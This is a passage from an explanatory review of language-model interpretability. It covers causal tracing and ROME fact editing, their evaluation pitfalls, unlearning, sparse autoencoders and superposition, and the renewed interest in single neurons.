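The best-known way to choose where to edit is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each fact three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The team saves all the internal vectors.
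2. In the corrupted run, the team adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the team repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved vector, such as the residual stream at "Needle" after layer 15. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries information the model needs.

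This denoising test shows which vectors are enough to restore the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors just before the answer also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model has almost finished computing the answer by then.

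The restored vector might already contain "Seattle", or it might only identify the Space Needle, with later layers looking up the city. To find out which, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward outputs at the name in their corrupted state and restored the vectors again. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring vectors from higher layers helped about as much as before. So the middle feed-forward layers seem to add something at the name that is needed for the answer. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference.

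Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers take in a subject's name and output facts about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies those facts to the end of the prompt. This pattern may not be general. Niu and colleagues traced grammatical rules as well as facts, and did not find two separate sites for grammar or for many of the facts.

### Rewriting one fact

Tracing only tests activations. To test the weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes a single feed-forward layer. Let *a* be the list of that layer's activations and *V* the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, so that the layer's output is *Va*. ROME has three steps:

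1. Record the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, and call their average *a*\*.
2. Search for an output vector *u* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer produces it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to normal, so that the Space Needle remains the same sort of thing.
3. Change *V* so that *a*\* produces *u*, while disturbing the outputs for other activations as little as possible.

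The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat V = V+\frac{(u-Va_*)\,(C^{-1}a_*)^{\top}}{a_*^{\top}C^{-1}a_*}$$

The matrix *C* describes how the layer's activations vary together on Wikipedia text. For any list of activations *a*, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\frac{a_*^{\top}C^{-1}a}{a_*^{\top}C^{-1}a_*}\,(u-Va_*).$$

The fraction equals 1 when *a* is *a*\*, so the Space Needle gets the full change. For a name with very different activations, the fraction should be close to 0. The change is always a multiple of the same vector, which is why the edit is called rank-one. The edit generally alters the output vectors of many neurons. ROME therefore edits the response to a direction in activation space and doesn't depend on finding a Space Needle neuron.

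The team tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a data set they built for the purpose. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. Afterwards it did so in nearly all cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. The edits had little effect on answers about similar subjects, such as other things in Seattle. The model preferred the right answer for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the target facts just as reliably, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40.4% of similar subjects. Editing knowledge neurons barely worked, as the model preferred the false answer in only 28.7% of cases.

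The edited models also wrote text that matched the new fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that he invented the first vaccine. It described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

Meng and colleagues tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalised best at layer 18, close to where they had found the strongest effect by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store facts.

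The edit is not enough evidence for that conclusion. The search in step 2 looks for any output that makes the model answer "Paris", regardless of which layers produce "Seattle". Suppose the edited layer normally adds 1 point to "Seattle" and the other layers add 6. If the edit makes this layer add 10 points to "Paris" instead, "Paris" wins by 10 to 6, even though 6 of the 7 points for "Seattle" remain. The edit would also work if the other layers had supplied all 7 points, since "Paris" would still win by 10 to 7.

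### Editing where the fact isn't

If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. Standard edits to this model target layers between 4 and 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

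They traced each fact, edited it at nine different layers and gave each edit a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 10% to 55%, the score is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to be slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

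These percentages overstate the result. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had very little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's poor score. However, they got similar results when they scored paraphrases, used another model and data set, and located facts by zeroing activations instead. They also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

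Tracing was most useful when the researchers made the editing task resemble it, by training the model to give the right answer when the subject's name was noisy. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points, and always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the traces.

Tracing finds where information is present while the model processes a sentence, whereas editing finds where a change in the weights can alter the answer. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough signal from one layer can override what five or ten others have added. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If they're right, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the new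 fact, but not that training put the old one there.

Tracing is also rather coarse. Hase and colleagues restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, and other traces use ten. Tracing can still help researchers choose which token to edit, since on average ROME works best at the last token of the name, where tracing finds the early effect. But researchers can use ROME without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgements, applies ROME at a software library's default layer instead.

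### Rome, the capital of Canada

An edit may change an answer without changing much else. Someone who comes to believe that Rome is the capital of Canada should also stop believing that Ottawa is. Niu and colleagues used the editing method ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But the edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

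The Ottawa answer is the more informative of the two. Rome is the capital of Italy, and a model that had fully incorporated the new fact could still output that, because the edit doesn't contradict it.

In another example, an edit changed the model's answer to "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer". When the prompt used "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" instead of "toothache", the edited model still produced "dentist".

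They then ran two larger tests. For symmetry, they edited facts about capitals and asked about them in reverse. For synonyms, they changed a person's field of work and asked for the person's occupation. If Anaxagoras's field becomes linguistics, for example, the model should call him a linguist. The synonym test did not include toothache or similar phrases.

| What they edited | What they asked next | GPT-2 XL: edit worked / next question correct | Llama 2 7B: edit worked / next question correct |
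|---|---|---|---|
| The country a city is capital of | The country's capital | 96.37% / 23.71% | 100% / 33.40% |
| A country's capital | The country the city is capital of | 99.79% / 25.17% | 100% / 33.64% |
| A person's field of work | The person's occupation | 99.82% / 52.35% | 100% / 58.36% |

These results are evidence against the idea that ROME changes a belief. The symmetry scores are weaker evidence against the idea that the edited weights store facts, because the reversal curse also affects facts that models learn in ordinary training. Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that their edits work in only one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits.

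The synonym scores are harder to explain away, because a person's occupation follows almost directly from their field, and both questions start from the same name. The edited association seems closer to "Anaxagoras, field of work, linguistics" than to a general idea of what Anaxagoras did.

Another test, portability, measures whether the model can use a new fact in a further step of reasoning. Niu and colleagues describe an example from a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, who changed the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin, although Harvard's main campus is in Cambridge, so a model that correctly says so might be marked wrong. In that evaluation, editing methods scored about 90% on rephrased questions but only about 50% on portability.

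Researchers call the consequences of an edited fact ripple effects. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model's answers about its country, local language and nearest river should change too, while its answers about the height and architect should stay the same. A full test would check both the answers that should change and those that should not, because an edit that makes the model say "Paris" or "France" to every question about the Space Needle would easily pass a test of the changes alone. Portability covers only some of the changes that should follow.

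An edit may have changed the original fact even if it fails a ripple test. A model might store the Space Needle's city and country as separate associations, as the Pythia experiments in the previous section suggest, so editing one would leave the other unchanged. But then the model's knowledge about the tower is stored in several places, and no single edit can change all of it.

### Letting the edited model finish its answer

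Even the near-perfect scores on the edited question itself depend on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct three models on questions they had originally got wrong. Edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

One cause is a testing method called teacher forcing. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model name Horacio Coppola as the husband of photographer Grete Stern. Under teacher forcing, the tester checks the model's first token, then feeds it the correct first token regardless, and checks the next. A model that would have begun with "Robert" on its own still gets credit for following "Horacio" with "Coppola".

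The usual tests also cut off the output once it is as long as the correct answer. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day, April 1st, followed by the claim that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the answer. In Llama 3 8B, ROME's score on plain questions was 95.4% with the cutoff and 47.8% when the model could stop on its own. With instructions added to the prompt, the score fell less, from 78.3% with the cutoff to 55.6% without it.

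The 38.5% average isn't a fair summary of editing at a located site, though, because it includes GRACE, which adds a separate memory to the model and scored 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% on the original questions and 41.1% on reworded ones. Fine-tuning scored 61.1% on the original questions without locating anything first, although ROME was clearly better in Llama 3 8B, with 69.1% against 56.0%. Some of the failures also have little to do with knowledge. A model that outputs "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" five times in a row has probably learned who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, but the edit has damaged its ability to end a sentence.

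The results after many edits are much worse. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each model and then tested all the edits. ROME scored 0.1% in all three models, and the models also lost nearly all their correct answers to unrelated questions. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, they edited 100 facts in five batches, and the score for the first batch fell as they added the others.

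One possible reason is that the fraction in ROME's formula that determines how much an edit affects another name is small but rarely exactly zero. If each edit changes the output for an unrelated name by 1% of a full edit, in a random direction, then 1,000 edits change it by about √1,000 × 1%, or 32%. The real damage is evidently greater, perhaps because the changes don't point in random directions or because each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already damaged. Adding a fact to a layer disturbs other facts that pass through it, as we would expect if facts share neurons.

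### Erased or only hidden?

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, without harming its other abilities. It should be a better test of storage than ROME, because its goal is to remove something rather than add a stronger signal. But researchers usually judge the result by the model's answers, and a model can stop giving an answer for reasons other than losing the knowledge.

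Suppose a model's existing weights add 10 points to the right answer's score. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave those weights unchanged and train another part of the model to subtract 12 points whenever the topic comes up. The model would get the question wrong in both cases, but only the first would remove the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared the neurons in each model with those in the original version. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

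*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) offers an explanation for why unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it. Existing methods train on the model's outputs and reward it for no longer giving the answer, which it can achieve by either suppressing the knowledge or forgetting it. Erasure can also be incomplete because most methods for erasing a concept concentrate on the feed-forward layers, and can miss information in the vectors that the model looks up for each token.

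Some researchers try to remove knowledge directly from a model's parameters. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, a method that separates the parameters into more interpretable parts, removes those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and recombines the rest. This is closer to what erasure should mean, but it depends on finding all the relevant parts, and a lower score on Harry Potter questions can't confirm that the method has found them all.

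### From influence to storage

An edit that changes an answer shows that the model's output depends on the edited weights, at least when the change is large enough. The same is true of the Obama neuron and the knowledge neurons in BERT. To show that a fact is stored there, we would need evidence that removing those weights, without adding a competing signal, makes the fact unavailable however we ask for it, but leaves intact related facts that don't depend on it. We would also need to rule out redundant copies elsewhere.

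These tests would be easier to judge on a model whose storage we already understood. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to build one by confining knowledge of a chosen subject, during training, to a subset of the parameters that researchers can later remove. The researchers used this method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Before the parameters are removed, causal tracing on biology facts in such a model should point to them. If it pointed somewhere else, we would have good reason to distrust its results in ordinary models.

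## Why did researchers move from neurons to directions?

The editing method ROME works on a direction instead of a single neuron. Researchers who only want to read a model's activations have also turned to directions, mostly because many neurons have no single clear meaning.

Inception v1, an image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites). Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, but she has an obvious connection to Aniston, whereas Korean text has no obvious connection to academic citations.

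We can't tell from this neuron's activation whether the model is reading Korean or a list of references. Ablating the neuron doesn't help much either, because doing so could impair the model on all four kinds of text.

### Three concepts in two numbers

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when the concepts are rare enough.

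Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept a vector of length 1, with the vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The model adds the vectors of the active concepts. A later layer reads out a concept by taking the dot product of that sum with the concept's vector. Any two of these vectors have a dot product of −0.5, so an active concept adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.5 from every other concept's reading. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes some of this interference.

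| Active concepts | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one concept is active, the model recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers the correct pair, but at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the model detects none of them.

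Both stored numbers are polysemantic. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, while the second is positive for B and negative for C. Either number alone would be confusing, even though each of the three directions has a clear meaning.

This only works if the concepts rarely occur together. If three concepts are each present half the time, independently of one another, then 57% of the inputs that contain any of them contain at least two, but that share falls to about 1% if each concept is present 1% of the time. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text. Few sentences mention Jennifer Aniston, for example, and even fewer mention both her and HTTP requests. A model can therefore represent many more concepts with only occasional mistakes.

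Real models also have many more dimensions than the triangle example. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768, and two random directions of length 1 in it typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. If 50 other concepts are active at full strength, their interference partly cancels and typically shifts a reading by only about 0.26. The number of almost perpendicular directions that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

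Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The networks learned from artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real models.

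A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for two kinds, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron. Some researchers now argue that the case for superposition was overstated in general.

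### Two ways to find a direction

If we know which concept we want, we can average the model's activation vectors over texts that contain it and subtract the average over texts that don't. Elhage and colleagues mention a gender direction, found by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the one for "man" or the reverse. The *d′* score compares the same two averages for one neuron at a time, while this difference of means combines the differences for all neurons into one vector, *d*.

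We can then test the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

If *d* represents Paris, the model should start to write about Paris as α increases. But a difference of means picks up anything that separates the two sets of texts. If most of the Paris texts are about holidays, the direction will partly represent holidays too. The method also can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

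A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for many directions at once and doesn't need labelled texts. It is a second network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here *x* is one of the model's activation vectors, and ReLU is the rectifier from the triangle example. For each feature, the encoder compares *x* with a template *eᵢ* to compute an activation *fᵢ*. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *dᵢ* by its activation and adds the results to a constant vector *c*, which gives *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. The *F* features together are called a dictionary, which usually has far more features than *x* has entries. The formula is almost the same as a feed-forward layer's, so we can think of the features as extra neurons that researchers attach to the model to read it.

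Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss as small as possible on average:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. With this term alone, the SAE could reconstruct *x* perfectly from features that are as hard to interpret as neurons. The second term penalises active features, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from only a few. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of *dᵢ* because the SAE could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

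The triangle shows why this should work. Building B from the two original numbers takes 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, for a total of 1.37. A feature that points straight at B needs an activation of only 1, so the second term favours B's own direction.

The same term also makes activations too low. If one feature with a direction of length 1 should have an activation of *s*, the loss is smallest at *s* − λ/2. Newer designs reduce this problem by keeping only a fixed number of the highest activations (TopK), or by setting activations below a learned threshold to zero and penalising the number of active features instead of the size of their activations (JumpReLU).

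### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken's team at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features.

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it above 5. The neuron that correlates best with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. As expected, ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Another SAE, trained on a second model with a different random starting point, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

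To see whether this was typical, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant roughly that the unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented. He based his scores on examples from the whole range of activations. This makes the result more convincing than one based only on the top examples, which Bolukbasi's team had shown to be misleading.

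The features didn't capture everything in the layer. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of its contribution to the model's predictions. An SAE with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

A one-layer model stores very little knowledge about the world, so it wasn't clear whether SAEs would find anything like a concept cell in a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

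The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, much as the Halle Berry cell responds to the actress. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the team had trained the SAE only on text.

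When the team forced the feature to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the same tendency for the bridge to take over the model's answers. This is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge, but weaker evidence about how Claude normally uses the feature, because ordinary text never produces such a high activation.

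Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It was active when the variable name "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not when the same typo appeared in English prose. It also responded to other errors, such as dividing by zero. Setting the feature to a high value made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and setting it to a large negative value made Claude predict the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. These two results are more specific than the bridge example, because each change affected the answer as we would predict if the feature represents code errors.

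These features don't seem to be copies of single neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

The name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted that the feature responds weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and they argue that strong activations matter more because they affect the model most. Both points can be right, because the feature identifies the bridge well if we count only high activations but badly if we count every activation above zero.

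### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have also used SAEs to find features that don't stand for any particular person or place. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

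The researchers compared how often each SAE feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names, then chose the features that separated the two groups well in all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that worked best across categories were in the middle layers.

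Ferrando's team then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model had refused a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer with the "known" direction added.

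They also changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence than steering alone that the model normally relies on this direction. The steering vectors had about twice the norm of the residual stream, so they could easily have caused unusual behaviour, although the team did compare them with random SAE features. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

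The SAEs were trained on the base model, before the extra training that teaches a chat model to decline such questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this extra training used a signal the base model already had. They also found that the "unknown" direction weakens the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the prompt.

A feature like this can affect whether the model answers, even if the feature contains no facts about Michael Jordan. Waydo's team had suggested that some apparent concept cells in the brain might likewise signal only familiarity.

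### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE only approximates the activations it reads. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so they could be missing up to 35%. When researchers steer a feature, they can add the missing part back to avoid disturbing the model more than necessary, but this doesn't explain what the missing part does.

Some of the information these dictionaries miss is clearly knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and the team estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need one with around a billion working features. About 65% of the largest dictionary's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a dictionary may contain far fewer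 useful features than its size suggests.

A model may use several other features to represent a borough that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. A missing feature therefore isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Similarly, CLIP could recognise San Francisco although OpenAI found no neuron for it.

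A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Other researchers have found that SAEs can produce features that look interpretable even from randomised networks.

### Features that split and merge

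The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Bricken's model, one feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) became three in a larger dictionary. In Claude, a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting. It isn't a serious problem by itself, because a larger dictionary might just describe the same concepts in more detail.

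Leask, Bussmann and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one.

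The loss is lower for the second solution, even though the model itself might have no unit for blue squares. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty for using both is 2λ. Their sum has length √2, so a single "blue square" feature pointing along it gives exactly the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ.

A similar saving can cause feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some contexts. If a Paris feature includes the direction for France, the SAE can leave its France feature off whenever the text mentions Paris. The France feature would then respond to Lyon and Marseille but not to Paris, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect Paris with France. Bricken's Arabic feature has a similar-looking gap. It isn't active on the common prefix "al-", exactly where another Arabic feature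 is active.

Leask's team trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 small, then added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the smallest SAE. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already captured, so they had to replace similar features rather than be added alongside them.

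They also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's features, to see whether those could be broken down further. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

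This makes it hard to treat the Einstein feature as the model's basic unit for Einstein. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so there may also be something specific to Einstein that they don't capture. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among SAE features, the problems SAEs were supposed to solve.

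### Losing to simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, so researchers began to test SAEs against simpler methods for the same tasks. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for making a model write about a chosen concept and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

The benchmark scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, then takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that can only talk about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore do badly if the user had asked for a recipe. Telling the model to include the concept worked much better than steering it with SAE features.

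In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests. They trained some linear probes on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B and others on SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on new kinds of data, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

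The ordinary probe instead did better. It scored 0.999 out of 1 for the area under the curve on new data, which included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that weren't in the probes' training data. The best single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data well. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between single features and the ordinary probe.

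An ordinary probe has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples of the exact concept it has to detect. Harmful intent might also be a vague mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't have a single feature for it. But the SAE had also lost information, since probes trained on its reconstruction of the activations did worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations.

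Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion over a wide range of data sets. SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing when the researchers found a stronger baseline.

These results, together with others like *AxBench*, led the DeepMind team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't conclude that SAEs were useless.

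### Replies and current uses

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs by relying on poor labels for their features. They matched features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and filtered out features that had little effect on the model's output. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while *AxBench* had used one strength for all.

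With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their objection is reasonable if we want to know whether a direction stands for baseball, though it matters less to someone who just wants the model to write about baseball.

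This result suggests that some useful directions were already in the dictionary but had the wrong label. Finding them took labelled data, though, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need any. With enough labelled examples, we could also find a direction by taking a difference of means.

SAEs are probably more useful when we don't yet know what to look for. While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith's team noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team fixed the data before the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and Engels's team, reports similar results with simpler methods here too.

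Researchers have also tried to fix the flaws in SAEs. Smith and colleagues singled out Matryoshka SAEs as promising because they seemed to reduce both absorption and merging. These SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes, so that the general features in the smaller dictionaries have to work without the more specific features in the larger ones.

Google DeepMind used this kind of training for Gemma Scope 2, a public collection that covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The company had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but it released the collection in December 2025 in response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out multi-step tasks.

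The collection also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. An SAE can show that Claude has one feature for Kobe Bryant and another for California, but to explain how the model gets from the player to the state, we also need to know how the two features are connected.

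## Why have some researchers returned to single neurons?

An SAE or transcoder only approximates the model, so a researcher who uses one to trace how Claude gets from Kobe Bryant to California is partly tracing the approximation. Studying the model's own neurons avoids this problem. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many of them fire on unrelated kinds of text, but in 2026 several groups argued that what a neuron does when it fires matters too. It adds a vector to the residual stream, which later layers use. The neuron that makes "John" more likely for both the password cracker and the Gospel looks confusing if we only read the texts that activate it, but much simpler once we know what it adds.

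### Measuring before the down-projection

The step that turns a feed-forward layer's activations into its output is called the down-projection because the output is a shorter list. In Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 entries. Researchers can look for units among the activations before the down-projection or among the output entries after it.

Arora and colleagues tried both activations and output entries while looking for circuits, which here means sets of units that are enough for the model to do a task. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output entries. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used output entries, which made neurons look far worse than they are.

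Suppose one neuron detects that a sentence has a plural subject. Before the down-projection, we can keep this signal by keeping one activation. The down-projection then spreads the signal across up to 4,096 entries, and we lose part of it with every entry we leave out.

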